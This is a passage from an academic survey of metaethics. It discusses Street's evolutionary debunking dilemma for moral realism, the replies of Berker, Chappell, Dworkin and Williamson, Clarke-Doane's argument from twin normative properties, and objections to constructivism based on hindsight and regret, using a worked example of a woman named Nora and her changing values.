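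She gives less support for the second premise. She calls scepticism about value far-fetched, and according to Berker she adds in later work that people have to reject it to keep making normative judgements at all. Berker replies that scepticism could still be true even if people can't coherently accept it while making such judgements. The premise is very plausible for judgements like "torturing people for fun is wrong". But somebody could be confident of many such judgements and still have no idea whether honesty matters more than loyalty, so ignorance of an independent truth is not far-fetched in a case like Nora's.

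### Third-factor explanations

Many realists reject the first premise instead, because they think they can explain why our values match the truth without the tracking account. In Berker's example, you tell a friend that you intend to stay home sick tomorrow, the friend believes you will, and you do. Your intention led to both the belief and the staying home, so the belief was accurate even though neither caused the other.

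A third-factor explanation has a similar structure. Small children die without care, which explains why people who thought they should look after their children left more descendants. According to a realist, the same fact may also make it true that parents should look after their children. Only the first link is causal, so people's beliefs can match moral truths without those truths causing anything. Robert Nozick offered an explanation of this kind in 1981, and David Enoch, David Copp and others have since used versions of it to answer Street. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, and that the dilemma therefore adds nothing to the doubts they already faced.

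Street has two objections. First, realists who offer this explanation assume that children's needs give parents reasons. Selection has presumably influenced that belief too, so the dilemma also applies to it. Second, they take for granted that what evolution led us to value is valuable, which is the point in question. She compares them to someone who sees six chairs, notes that evolution produced the eyesight that detected them, and concludes that this eyesight is reliable. A better defence is that solid objects can injure or feed an animal, so animals that could detect them tended to survive. We rely on our senses for this defence as well, but Street thinks it still gives us a good reason to trust them.

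Berker doubts that the evolutionary argument rules out such a standard. If we found a history book of unknown origin that described how people had checked such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones, that description would give us no reason to trust the book. Berker concludes that Street has run into the very old problem of how to show that our most basic ways of forming beliefs are reliable without relying on them. The problem would remain even if the evidence for evolution were a hoax, and it affects perception as much as ethics.

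### Is Street's own view any safer?

Berker also argues that Street's constructivism faces the dilemma as much as realism does. Street can explain why people are often right about their own reasons, because on her view judging that you have a reason makes it so, unless that judgement conflicts with one you hold more deeply. But we can ask how she knows that reasons depend on judgements in this way rather than in some other conceivable way. Street answers that constructivism follows from every standpoint, but Berker disputes this.

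Even if Street is right about that dependence, it accounts for only some of our judgements. Ines can't make her opinion about her brother's reasons true just by holding it, and the new Nora can't make it true that she had good reason to report frauds ten years ago just by thinking so. By Berker's argument, Nora needs some other explanation of why she is likely to be right, just as a realist does.

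Nora could try to find out what she used to value, which is an ordinary question about psychology, and then work out what reasons she had. This seems a good answer, and Berker points out that a realist can give the same kind of answer. A realist who knows that suffering gives people reasons only has to find out who is suffering. Both investigations start from a claim about what reasons depend on, and Street and the realist each have to explain how they know that claim is true.

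### Trusting some starting points over others

Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, thinks realists only need to show that they can reasonably go on trusting their moral beliefs, given everything else they believe. They shouldn't try to convince a sceptic who questions everything, since nobody could. On this view, if realists think helping others is good and learn that evolution made humans inclined to help, they can conclude that evolution took humans in roughly the right direction.

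In an unpublished essay that Chappell quotes, Street says this is like insisting, without independent reason, that you have won the New York Lottery. Chappell replies that lottery tickets have equal chances because a random draw picks the winner, whereas no random draw settled what is valuable. Chappell considers it far more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and sees no reason in Street's argument to think otherwise. In the formula above, Chappell is defending people's starting odds, which a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave unchanged.

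On Chappell's view, people can have moral knowledge if they have the right sort of psychology, which might include taking the badness of pain as a starting point. They may be lucky to have that psychology, but it isn't luck when they use it and get things right. Chappell compares this to our response to someone who takes every past sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow. Such a person could be consistent, and we couldn't refute them without relying on our own way of learning from experience, but few of us lose confidence in that way of learning as a result.

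If Chappell is right, the new Nora may know that she has improved, even though the old Nora would disagree. Chappell thinks disagreement matters when it suggests that someone has made a mistake, as when two thermometers give different readings. But neither Nora has made an error of logic or fact. Their disagreement shows only that another consistent set of values exists, which the new Nora could have realised by imagining one.

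But the old Nora could have defended her loyalty in the same way. Chappell accepts that there is no neutral test for which of them has the right psychology. The defence explains how a person could know that her values had improved, but it won't help an undecided friend find out whether Nora is such a person.

### Can anyone doubt morality from outside it?

In *Objectivity and Truth*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1996) questions whether any argument from outside ethics could show that there are no moral truths. He describes people arguing about abortion in a case of serious fetal abnormality. One person thinks it is forbidden, another that it is required, and a third that it is permitted but not required. A fourth says that all of them are mistaken, because moral judgements can't be true or false. Dworkin thinks the fourth position has the same practical implication as the third, that it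 is a mistake either to demand or to oppose the abortion on moral grounds. He concludes that the fourth position is itself a moral one and needs moral arguments to support it, even if the person who holds it claims to be standing outside the argument.

By the same reasoning, people who say there is no fact about whether Nora improved are taking the position that neither set of values is better. Evolutionary biology can't establish that position without a premise about value.

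Street replied to Dworkin's essay, subtitled "You'd Better Believe It", with one subtitled "You'd Better Rethink It". According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about her essay, she is willing to treat the dispute as one within ethics, and argues that realism fails there too. Dworkin believes that torture would be wrong whatever anyone valued, but he also has to accept that a long and messy series of natural causes led people to think so. Street allows that those causes may even have been likely to lead people to the truth, but she finds this puzzling and thinks it needs an explanation. Dworkin can't say that moral truths caused our beliefs, because he doesn't think they cause anything, and he ends up treating the match between our beliefs and the truth as a brute fact.

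This is a better argument against Dworkin than against a sceptic. Dworkin is willing to say we know genocide is wrong, so he already accepts Street's premise that we are not hopelessly ignorant about value. He has to deny that an unexplained match is a reason for doubt. *A Normative Approach to Moral Realism* describes him as choosing between moral objectivity and the consequences of giving it up, which he thinks include countenancing genocide. Street would reject that choice, since she can condemn genocide by her own values. Simon Blackburn, who thinks people can speak of moral truth from within their own attitudes, denies in *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such* that his view is as badly off as the realism she attacks.

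### Is moral progress evidence of moral facts?

Realists might look for evidence in history instead. People in many societies once accepted slavery and later came to condemn it. Perhaps they did so because they discovered that it was wrong, much as doctors came to believe in bacteria because there were bacteria to discover.

Realists who think that moral facts cause nothing can't use this argument, at least if the explanation is supposed to be causal, but those who identify moral facts with natural ones can. They might say that the injustice of slavery consisted partly in the suffering of enslaved people, which led to revolts and won sympathy for abolition. But antirealists can point to the same suffering and revolts, and adding that the suffering would have been unjust whatever anyone valued doesn't help explain the revolts.

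Street considers a similar argument about bias against outsiders. A realist might admit that the adaptive link account explains this bias, but say that people came to reject the bias because they were tracking the truth. She answers that people can reject an evaluative tendency because of their other values. For example, someone who cares about suffering and wants to treat similar cases alike may find no good reason to care less about a foreigner's pain than a neighbour's. On a constructivist view, this person has corrected a real mistake. Antirealists can therefore accept that moral progress has occurred, and some define it by how well a morality performs its social functions.

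The same history has other possible explanations. People may have learned facts that undermined old prejudices, while their basic values stayed the same. Trade may have made them depend on outsiders, so that they extended an old habit of returning favours to more people. Some of the changes may be random drift, which looks like progress to the people who end up with the resulting values.

This history is evidence of independent moral facts only if it is more likely if there are such facts than if there aren't. Calling it progress doesn't show that, since it assumes the changes were for the better. Without that assumption, we know only that many people stopped thinking that outsiders matter less. A long trend in one direction would be surprising if values only drifted, but not if people were making their values more consistent or learning more about one another. Agreement between distant cultures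 is also fairly weak evidence, because all humans share an evolutionary history and probably many of their initial attitudes.

Creatures with very different initial attitudes would be a better test. Suppose intelligent social insects began by valuing individuals only for their use to the colony, then reasoned their way to the view that each individual matters for its own sake. If nothing in their original values supported that conclusion, antirealists would find it hard to explain how the insects reached it.

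## If an outside standard existed, would it settle which values to have?

Suppose that realists are right, that honesty deserves a weight of 0.6 whatever anyone values, and that Nora and her friends know this. By that standard, her values improved, because her new weight of 0.8 is closer to 0.6 than her old weight of 0.2. But there may be another standard, just as independent of what anyone values, by which her values got worse. Some philosophers argue that the friends would then still have to decide which standard to go by.

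### Two communities with different uses of "good"

Street's 2006 article includes an argument of this kind about realists who identify goodness with a natural property. The best known are the Cornell realists. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (Brogaard and Slote, 2022) sets out their three main claims before arguing against them. The first is that moral properties are natural kinds, as gold is. The second is that they are identical to, or depend on, properties we can describe by their functions. The third is that those properties causally regulate how people use words like "good", much as contact with gold has influenced how people use the word "gold".

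Suppose people's attitudes in two towns have led them to use "good" differently. In Nora's town, people use it for whatever helps strangers trust one another, and an honesty weight of 0.6 does that best. In the other town, people use it for whatever keeps friends together, and the best weight for that is 0.3. People in each town can say that what they call "good" would still be good even if everybody's attitudes changed, because they are using the word in their own present sense.

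Street thinks that two such communities would be "simply talking past each other" when they seemed to disagree about what is good. No standard independent of their attitudes would determine whose sense of the word was better. She therefore doesn't count this view as realism. A realist in her sense has to hold that both communities mean the same thing by "good" and that at most one of them is right about what it is. Anyone who holds that has to face her Darwinian dilemma.

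R. M. Hare had described a similar case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals and applies their word for "good" to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to bold people who collect a lot of scalps. Hare thought they would understand each other perfectly well, because both use the word to commend people, and would really disagree about whom to commend.

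Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used this kind of case against the Cornell realists in 1991. They adapted Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water", but they mean XYZ, so they aren't contradicting us when they say that water isn't H₂O. In Horgan and Timmons's version, Moral Twin Earth, a property concerning duties regulates people's use of "right", while a property concerning good consequences regulates ours. If the Cornell realists' account were correct, we would again mean different things, so we wouldn't be disagreeing if we said that it is right to kill one person to save five and they said that it isn't. Horgan and Timmons thought this would clearly be a disagreement, and concluded that the account gets the meaning of moral words wrong.

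### Could both communities be right?

Williamson (2021) replies in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* that Street's case doesn't count against realism as she defines it, because both communities might be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If people had used the numeral "2" for the number three, "E = mc²" would have expressed something false, but that doesn't make physics depend on our minds. Similarly, a town's attitudes determine which property it calls "good", but not which weight for honesty has that property. Williamson makes the same reply in *Good as Usual* (2025).

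Williamson calls properties that matter only to some creatures "parochial" and thinks they are common. When a leopard chases an impala, catching it would be good for the leopard and bad for the impala. Neither animal is mistaken, and what nourishes or kills them doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Water is parochial too, since H₂O plays a large part in our lives and none in the lives of people on Twin Earth.

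Williamson also points out that the communities might still disagree about whose distinction is more natural, meaning closer to a real division in the world. But Williamson concedes that the communities could be completely symmetrical, as Street imagines, with neither distinction more natural than the other.

This seems a good reply to Street's definition, but it makes independent standards very easy to find. On Williamson's theory of properties, every predicate corresponds to a property, however complicated or pointless. So there is a property of giving honesty a weight of 0.6, another of giving it 0.3, and so on for every number. Nora's friends already knew that her values had moved closer to some of these numbers and further from others, but they wanted to know which number to care about.

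Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, borrows a case from Karen Bennett that suggests independence from our minds isn't enough for objectivity. Some bars sell "appletinis", made with sour apple liqueur, and purists deny that these are martinis. Suppose linguists discover that "martini" in English means any alcoholic drink in a V-shaped glass. Then appletinis are martinis, and they would have been martinis even if everyone had used the word as purists do, just as cats would have had four legs even if "cat" had meant ostrich. Yet whether appletinis are martinis doesn't feel like an objective question, because we could so easily have used the word differently.

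Sider concludes that we should also consider the other meanings a word could have had while serving the same purpose. If a sentence containing the word would be true on some of these meanings and false on others, that may show the matter isn't objective. People in both towns use "good" in much the same way, to commend things and guide choices, so "0.6 is a good weight for honesty" seems to fail this test.

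But Sider doesn't let every alternative meaning count. If Mars had exactly one atom of lithium, someone could define "lithium-minus" to cover all lithium except that atom. It would still be an objective matter whether Mars had lithium, because lithium is a real kind of thing and lithium-minus is an arbitrary invention. Realists about value could hope to show that the far town's goodness is more like lithium-minus.

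### The new open question

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees with Williamson about truth and meaning but thinks a practical problem remains. Clarke-Doane, who first gave the argument in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), grants for the sake of argument that realism is true and that we know what we ought to do. For any kind of "ought" there is a twin property, ought-twin, which applies to different actions. Even if we knew all about both properties, we would still have to choose between doing what we ought to do and doing what we ought-twin to do.

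The name comes from an older argument, made by David Hume and G. E. Moore, that knowing something has a descriptive property, such as being pleasant, leaves open whether it is good. Clarke-Doane claims that knowing what we ought to do similarly leaves open what to do, as long as claims about what we ought to do state facts.

Suppose Nora ought to give honesty a weight of 0.6 and ought-twin to give it a weight of 0.3, with the remaining weight going to loyalty in each case. As before, reporting the fraud scores 10 for honesty and concealing it scores 10 for loyalty.

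| Standard | Weight for honesty | Old Nora's distance from it | New Nora's distance from it | Total for concealing | Total for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ought-twin | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 |

Nora ought to report the fraud, and her values have improved. She also ought-twin to conceal it, and her values have deteriorated-twin. All four claims are true together, and none depends on what anybody thinks, but Nora can't both report the fraud and conceal it.

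The choice of 0.3 isn't special. The midpoint between Nora's old and new weights is 0.5, so her change brings her closer to any standard above 0.5 and takes her further from any standard below it. Any change from one weight to another brings an agent closer to the standards on one side of the midpoint and takes the agent further from those on the other. If every weight corresponds to a property, every such change is an improvement by some of these standards and a deterioration by others.

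Nora has already changed, but she might still have to decide whether to try to recover her old loyalty, and her friends might have to decide whether to encourage their children to become more like her.

Clarke-Doane accepts that Nora ought to follow the ought standard, since that is what "ought" means. We can also grant that she has most reason to follow it, and that doing so would be rational and good. But she also ought-twin to follow the ought-twin standard, has most reason-twin to follow it, and would be rational-twin to do so. Each standard supports following itself, much as the old Nora and the new Nora each preferred their own values.

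Unlike Horgan and Timmons, Clarke-Doane doesn't rely on any theory of what moral words mean. Many philosophers think that any word that guides people's lives as "good" guides ours must refer to the same property. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund explores this idea and whether there could be alternative normative concepts, which guide action as ours do but apply to different things. If there couldn't be such concepts, the two towns would mean the same by "good". But the property of keeping friends together would still exist, and even if Nora knew exactly what "ought" refers to, she could still wonder whether to be guided by that property.

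Realists often worry that our moral beliefs might be false. If Clarke-Doane is right, they should worry just as much that our beliefs might be true but about the wrong property, since either way we would do the wrong things. The word "wrong" here also has a counterpart that refers to a different property, which makes the worry hard to state. Some realists would say this shows that the worry is confused.

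### Motivation

Some realists, called externalists about motivation, think that people can know what they ought to do without being at all inclined to do it. They might say that Nora has failed to be moved by what she knows. Clarke-Doane replies that her problem isn't motivation, because she still has to decide what to do, however eager she is to act on her decision. Her problem also differs from weakness of will, in which people decide to do something and then fail to do it.

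### Are some properties privileged?

Another rejoinder is that ought is a more natural property than ought-twin. Nelson Goodman's example of an unnatural property is grue, which applies to things that are green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined so far are grue as well as green, but we still expect the rest to be green. Clarke-Doane attributes the view that normative properties are the most natural ones to Mark van Roojen (2006) and to David Enoch and Tristram McPherson (2017). If this view is right, realists can hope to dismiss ought-twin as we dismiss grue. This seems to be what many realists want, because then reality itself would favour one of the standards.

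Clarke-Doane replies with a dilemma. Suppose first that naturalness isn't normative, so that calling a property natural describes it without recommending it. Then it is unclear why Nora should care about it. Eklund imagines two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word happens to pick out a more natural property, perhaps because all the foods its members like contain a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. Similarly, if a weight of 0.3 turned out to match some simple law of psychology and 0.6 didn't, few of Nora's friends would take that as a reason for her to go back to 0.3.

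Suppose naturalness is normative, so that we should be guided by natural properties. Then there is also naturalness-twin, which ought-twin has and ought lacks, and we have to choose again, this time between naturalness and naturalness-twin.

This part of the dilemma draws on Dasgupta's *Realism and the Absence of Value*, which is about natural properties in science, not ethics. According to Sider, Dasgupta thinks that anyone who believes in natural properties must also think it is objectively better to theorise in terms of them. For example, believers think scientists should look for simple laws about natural properties rather than equally simple "shmlaws" about properties like grue. Dasgupta asks what could explain why scientists should do this. Believers might say that looking for laws is part of what "should" means, but other people could define "shmould" so that scientists shmould look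 for shmlaws. Dasgupta calls the lack of an explanation "the problem of missing value", and suggests that the world has no built-in categories and that we project our own onto it.

Dasgupta (2023), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, makes the related claim that objectivity is partly normative, in a way that we can't reduce to facts about nature. If that is right, realists can't settle the matter by pointing out that ought is objective, because that would be another normative claim, and presumably ought-twin would be objective-twin. Dasgupta has also argued that irreducible normativity doesn't exist. Together, these claims imply that nothing is objective in this sense.

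Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, offers two replies on behalf of people who believe in natural properties. The first is that the value of naturalness doesn't need the kind of explanation Dasgupta asks for, and the second is that Dasgupta and other antirealists face a similar challenge. The second reply may show that the problem isn't a reason to prefer antirealism, but it doesn't help Nora choose between the standards.

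Realists could instead deny that there are any twin properties. Perhaps only a few properties exist, and ought is one of them while ought-twin isn't. Clarke-Doane finds this awkward, since people who think properties are scarce don't usually expect moral ones to be among the few. Williamson has a different reason to reject it. Mathematicians rely on the principle that if zero has a property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then every natural number has it. They apply this principle to any property they can define, without first checking whether it is one of the few that exist.

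Clarke-Doane thinks that Nora could ask whether to be guided by ought at all, even if ought-twin didn't exist. She might go by the facts about the fraud and its victims instead. Clarke-Doane quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".

### Is there really a second question?

Perhaps the most direct reply is that when Nora wonders whether to report the fraud, she is wondering whether she ought to report it, so once she knows the answer she has nothing left to settle. If she says "I know I ought to, but shall I?", she is either confused or reluctant.

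Clarke-Doane considers two things "settle" might mean. It might describe a factual relation between knowing that one ought to do something and having resolved to do it. But then a parallel relation, settling-twin, holds between knowing what one ought-twin to do and having resolved-twin to do it, and Nora can ask whether to go by settling or settling-twin. Alternatively, calling the matter settled might express a commitment to report the fraud. Then no further question arises, but only because Nora has made a commitment, not because she has gained more knowledge.

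A realist might also appeal to a rule of rationality, such as the rule that anyone who knows they ought to do something must intend to do it. Perhaps someone who ignored this rule wouldn't count as an agent. But rationality-twin would likewise require people to intend what they ought-twin to do, and someone who ignored that requirement wouldn't count as an agent-twin. Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from agency faces a similar problem, known as the shmagency objection.

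Clarke-Doane has answered each rejoinder by adding "twin" to its main term, and realists can reasonably ask whether that should always work. Sider discusses a reply to Dasgupta, inspired by Jonathan Schaffer, that the twins change the subject. If we ask what scientists should aim for, what they shmould aim for is irrelevant, just as the fact that six out of ten scientists prefer bubble gum to lollipops would be. Nora could say the same about ought-twin.

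Sider thinks anyone who answers Dasgupta will eventually have to say this, but that it is too early to say it if the twin makes our own standard look arbitrary. For example, P. F. Strawson argued that learning from experience is reasonable because that is part of what "reasonable" means. Sider imagines people who do the opposite. The more black ravens they see, the more they expect the next one not to be black, and they could say that this is part of what they mean by "reasonable". Many people find Strawson's argument unsatisfying for this reason, although few of them stop learning from experience.

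That comparison helps realists somewhat. Clarke-Doane accepts that there are twins for every kind of "ought", including the kind that governs belief. So if twins deprive morality of its authority, they also deprive evidence of its authority, including any evidence that Clarke-Doane is right. A realist could conclude that the argument is flawed, or that a standard can have authority even if knowing about it doesn't settle what to do. But it doesn't follow that 0.6 is like learning from experience and 0.3 is like expecting the opposite, because almost everyone learns from experience, while plenty of thoughtful people would side with the old Nora.

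Sarah McGrath (2025) suggests that realists could instead expect less from normative facts. People deciding what to do may only need to think about the underlying reasons. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, you only need to know that the child is drowning, that you can help, and that nobody else will. You don't also have to check that helping would be good, and Bernard Williams thought that someone who did so would have "one thought too many". On McGrath's suggestion, normative theories explain why we should do what we should do.

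Clarke-Doane accepts that deliberation may work like this, but thinks it makes ethical theory no more practical than psychology. That seems too harsh in cases like Nora's. Her reasons include her friend's trust and the victims' losses. She knows about both but is unsure how much each matters, and a theory that explained this might well change her mind. But McGrath's suggestion doesn't explain why she should accept that theory's weights rather than those of a twin theory.

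### Authority without a decision

None of this shows that a stance-independent standard is impossible. Clarke-Doane thinks that realism is true and even "cheap", and the argument against its practical importance assumes that people can know normative facts. Suppose the old Nora learned that honesty deserves a weight of 0.6 and carried on as before. She would be making a mistake, whatever anyone thought of it. In that sense the standard applies to her, which is part of what Korsgaard was asking realists about. But if Clarke-Doane is right, knowing this would not settle for her whether to avoid mistakes or mistakes-twin.

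The argument also applies to constructivism. The argument depends on cognitivism, the view that judgements about what we ought to do state facts, but not on whether those facts depend on our values. For Street, Nora's reasons are whatever follows from her own deepest values. We can define reasons-twin as whatever follows from the values she had ten years ago. Nora can know what follows from each set of values and still wonder which to act on.

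Street could say that the old values no longer bear on Nora, but we can also construct twins from a single standpoint. When we applied Berker's scores for strength and centrality to the old Nora, loyalty came out deeper if we added the scores, and honesty came out deeper if we multiplied them. She could therefore have most reason-by-addition to conceal the fraud and most reason-by-multiplication to report it. Both follow from values she holds at the same time, so asking what she cares about won't tell her which formula to use.

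Street may have one advantage over realists, because she thinks that judging that you have a reason is by its nature motivating. If Nora judges that she has conclusive reason to report the fraud, she is already inclined to do it. But before making any such judgement, she could work out what follows from her values, as an exercise in logic and psychology. Street holds that the fact Nora would learn this way is the same as the fact that she has a reason, yet Nora could know it without having decided anything.

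Clarke-Doane thinks only some non-cognitivists avoid the problem. These non-cognitivists hold that asking what one ought to do is asking what to do, and that the answer is a decision or something close to one, such as an intention. Nora can believe both that she ought to report the fraud and that she ought-twin to conceal it, but she can't do both, so forming an intention to do one settles what to do. On this view, a friend who calls the change in Nora's values an improvement is taking a stand on how much honesty should count, and someone who sides with the old Nora can take the opposite stand without getting any fact wrong.

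## Can a constructivist say that a person's former values were worse?

A friend who says that Nora's values improved may just be endorsing honesty. But people who say this about their own values often also mean that their former selves had reasons they failed to see. Street can agree if those reasons followed from other things the person valued at the time. Her critics have focused on cases in which the reasons didn't follow from anything else the person valued.

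### Reasons that people see only in hindsight

Jaeger raised the problem in *The Wisdom of Hindsight and the Limits of Humean Constructivism* (2015). People sometimes realise that they had a reason to do something years ago, although they didn't recognise it then. New information can explain this, as when a woman learns that a neighbour she ignored was seriously ill. In other cases, people recognise the reason only because their values have changed. In Jaeger's example, someone called Lynn goes through such a change and then claims to have had a reason before it. This claim can be true only if the reason already existed. On Street's view, the reason could have come only from Lynn's standpoint at that time, which didn't yet include the values needed to produce it.

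Saying that the earlier Lynn was a different person doesn't help. Jaeger replies that the later Lynn's thoughts would still be evidence of the reasons the earlier Lynn had. Realists such as Parfit can accept this, because they can hold that reasons endure even if persons don't.

Constructivists can point out that such claims, like people's approval of their present values, are weak evidence. A man who joins a violent sect may say that he always had reason to cut off his family and only now sees it. But Jaeger doesn't need every such claim to be true. Humean constructivism is false if even one person did have such a reason all along and nothing in their earlier values supported it.

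Greif builds a new objection on Jaeger's, using a case of regret. Alex (not the smoker, though Greif gives both the same name) used to belong to the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist organisation. He has stopped being a racist and deeply regrets what he did. He learned no relevant new facts about the people he used to hate. Nor did he have any suppressed commitment to kindness or equality that was strong enough to count decisively against his racism. The argument then runs as follows:

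1. If Alex is right to regret having been a member, he should not have been one.
2. If he should not have been one, he had a conclusive reason at the time not to be.
3. He had that reason only if it followed from his values at the time, together with the facts.
4. It didn't follow from them.
5. So Alex is not right to regret having been a member.

Step 3 applies Street's own test of withstanding scrutiny to the young Alex. Constructivists can look for a way to say that he did have a reason to leave, or they can try to make sense of his regret without such a reason. Otherwise they have to accept that he is mistaken.

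### Did the young Alex really have no reason to leave?

Greif allows that step 4 would be false if the young Alex's values had enough in common with his later ones. For example, he might have cared about kindness all along and ignored what it implied about his evenings with the Klan. He would then have had a reason to leave, and he could now regret ignoring that reason.

Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, argues that reasons depend on a person's whole set of values, so a person can keep a reason when one value changes. In Mitchell's example, Okamura is devoted to his cousin Matsuoka, who grows up to be a drunk and a gambler. When Matsuoka robs somebody at knifepoint, Okamura stops regarding him as a friend. But Okamura still believes in standing by relatives and preserving the family's honour, so he may still have a reason to help Matsuoka.

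If something like this is true of Alex, his change resembles a case in Harman (1978). Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but both may be subject to the same principle of following local law and custom. Similarly, kindness might have required the young Alex to leave the Klan and might require the older Alex to make amends.

This reply is the easiest for Street to accept, since it uses only what her theory already contains, and it preserves all of Alex's remorse. But it makes his reasons depend on how thoroughly racist he was. It implies that only a half-hearted Klansman had a reason to leave, yet many people would think a wholehearted one had more to regret.

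Mitchell would expect wholehearted cases to be rare, because evolution has left nearly everyone with some sympathy and some inclination to cooperate. That seems right about parents and children, Mitchell's main example. It is less reassuring about racism, because Mitchell accepts that sympathy weakens outside a person's own circle, and the Klan's victims were outside its members' circles.

Knowing more about the future might not have helped the young Alex either. Jaeger mentions Richard Brandt's view that it is rational to act on the desires that survive vivid reflection on all the relevant information, including what is going to happen. Alex would have learned that he would become ashamed of the Klan, but a committed young racist would probably take this as a warning that his resolve would weaken.

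### Whose values decide?

On Street's view, a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, not on the values of whoever is talking about them. Guardo compares this to a theory of knowledge defended by Jason Stanley, on which whether you know something can depend on how much is at stake for you, but not on how much is at stake for whoever is talking about you.

Suppose that the speaker's values counted instead. The results would differ whenever the two Alexes talk about each other:

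| Speaker | Claim | If the agent's values decide | If the speaker's values decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Alex | "I have conclusive reason to leave the Klan" | False | False |
| Older Alex | "I had conclusive reason to leave the Klan" | False | True |
| Young Alex | "When I am older I will have conclusive reason to stay out" | True | False |
| Older Alex | "I have conclusive reason to stay out" | True | True |

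If the speaker's values determine what someone has reason to do, the older Alex is right that he had reason to leave. But the young Alex was also right when he said he had no such reason. The two don't disagree, because the older Alex is saying that his present values support leaving, and the young Alex could have accepted that. Greif explains that Street rejects this option because she wants people to be able to disagree about what someone has reason to do.

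She would also lose her reply to Korsgaard's question about authority, because the young Alex could fairly ask why an older man's values should have any authority over him.

Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends Humean constructivism and looks to the philosophy of language for help with people whose values are repugnant but consistent. Barros favours combining constructivism with non-indexical contextualism. On this theory, a sentence has the same content whoever utters it, but the standards in the speaker's context determine whether it is true. If we apply the theory to Alex, the younger Alex denied exactly what the older Alex asserts, so their claims at least conflict.

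It may not be the kind of conflict that Street wants, however. Some philosophers treat tense in the same way. On their view, "Alex is in the Klan" has one content, which was true when he was 25 and is false now. A neighbour who said it then and denies it now has asserted and denied the same thing, but she hasn't changed her mind, and she was right both times. The two Alexes would be in much the same position, but the older one wants to say that the younger one was wrong.

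### Counting every year of a life

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, uses the name currentism for the view that people's reasons depend only on what they care about now, and lists Street among its supporters. Shemmer describes a young hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff and doesn't care that a fall could leave him in a wheelchair. Currentists think his future suffering gives him no reason to be careful unless it is connected to something he cares about now.

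A constructivist could say instead that a person's standpoint includes everything the person values over a whole life. The older Alex's values would then have counted even when he was young, and they might have given him a conclusive reason to leave the Klan. This reply is a reconstruction, but the philosopher David Sobel has defended the part about the future. As Shemmer explains, Sobel thinks that if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. The person is the same at both times, so the later concerns are also that person's own.

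Shemmer replies that your birthday in ten years will be your birthday, but that this gives you no reason to celebrate it today. The argument Shemmer is answering would also make past concerns count, with odd results. If you once wanted to dig a ditch to protect your house from floods, you would still have a reason to dig it after a hurricane had destroyed the house. An accountant who wanted to be a firefighter as a child would have a reason to join the fire brigade.

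Sobel suggests avoiding the last result by counting only desires about the time at which people have them. Shemmer finds this ad hoc, and it wouldn't help Alex, because it would exclude his wish that he had never joined the Klan, which is about a time decades before he had the wish. His dislike of the remorse he feels now would still count, and perhaps it gave the young Alex a reason to spare him that remorse. But the young Alex could have done this by making sure that he never changed his mind.

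Without Sobel's restriction, we have to decide how much each stage of a life counts. Suppose that Alex was a racist from the age of 20 to 30. Each year of the young Alex's values contributes 6 points against leaving the Klan, and each year of the older Alex's values contributes 4 points in favour, assuming that we can compare the two. If he lives for *n* years after his change, the total in favour of leaving is

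4*n* − 60.

The total is positive only if *n* is more than 15. If Alex dies in a car crash at 42, the total is −12, and he had more reason to stay in the Klan. If he lives to 50, the total is +20, and he had more reason to leave. So whether he had more reason to leave at 25 could depend on whether he dies in an accident 17 years later.

The result is worse if the order is reversed. A man who opposes racism for twenty years and is then a racist for forty gets a total of 80 − 240 = −160, so he had reason to join the Klan while he still despised it. Giving later years more weight, on the grounds that people get wiser, would also give this man's racism more weight. To give more weight to the years when his values were better, we would already need a standard for judging which values are better.

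### Regret without a reason to have acted differently

If the young Alex had no reason to leave, a constructivist may still be able to defend his regret. Greif suggests on the constructivist's behalf that regret might really be about the present. When Alex says he regrets his past, he would be showing that he opposes racism, not condemning his former self. This would make his regret consistent with Street's view, but Greif says its defenders would have to explain why regret seems to be about the past.

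A constructivist would find that difficult. Suppose Alex has been tormented for years by the memory of his part in a racist beating, and then learns that he was in hospital that night and has confused the event with someone else's story. He would stop regretting the beating at once, although he opposes racism as much as before. While he still believed the memory, he may also have felt worst when he was alone, with nobody to demonstrate anything to.

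A better reply is that Alex does regret his past deeds, but this may not require him to have had a reason to act differently. Greif supports step 1 by saying that it would be strange to regret something deeply while thinking it was fine. That is true, but a deed can be terrible even if the person who did it had no reason, by his own values, to refrain.

Harman drew a similar distinction in an earlier paper on moral relativism. He thought it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews, because anyone who makes that kind of judgement assumes that Hitler had some motive for refraining. But he saw nothing odd in calling Hitler evil. In the same way, the older Alex could say that he used to be a cruel man with vile opinions, without claiming that he had a reason to leave the Klan.

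Street can't simply adopt this distinction, because she assumes that claims about what is good or bad can be restated as claims about somebody's reasons. If the young Alex's deeds were terrible, somebody must have a reason to respond to them in some way. The older Alex may have such reasons even if the young Alex had none. He may have reason to be ashamed, to apologise to the people he hurt, and to keep his nephews away from the Klan. These reasons can follow from his present values, so they can pass Street's test. He can have reason now to regret what he did in the past, just as a widow can have reason now to grieve for a death twenty years ago.

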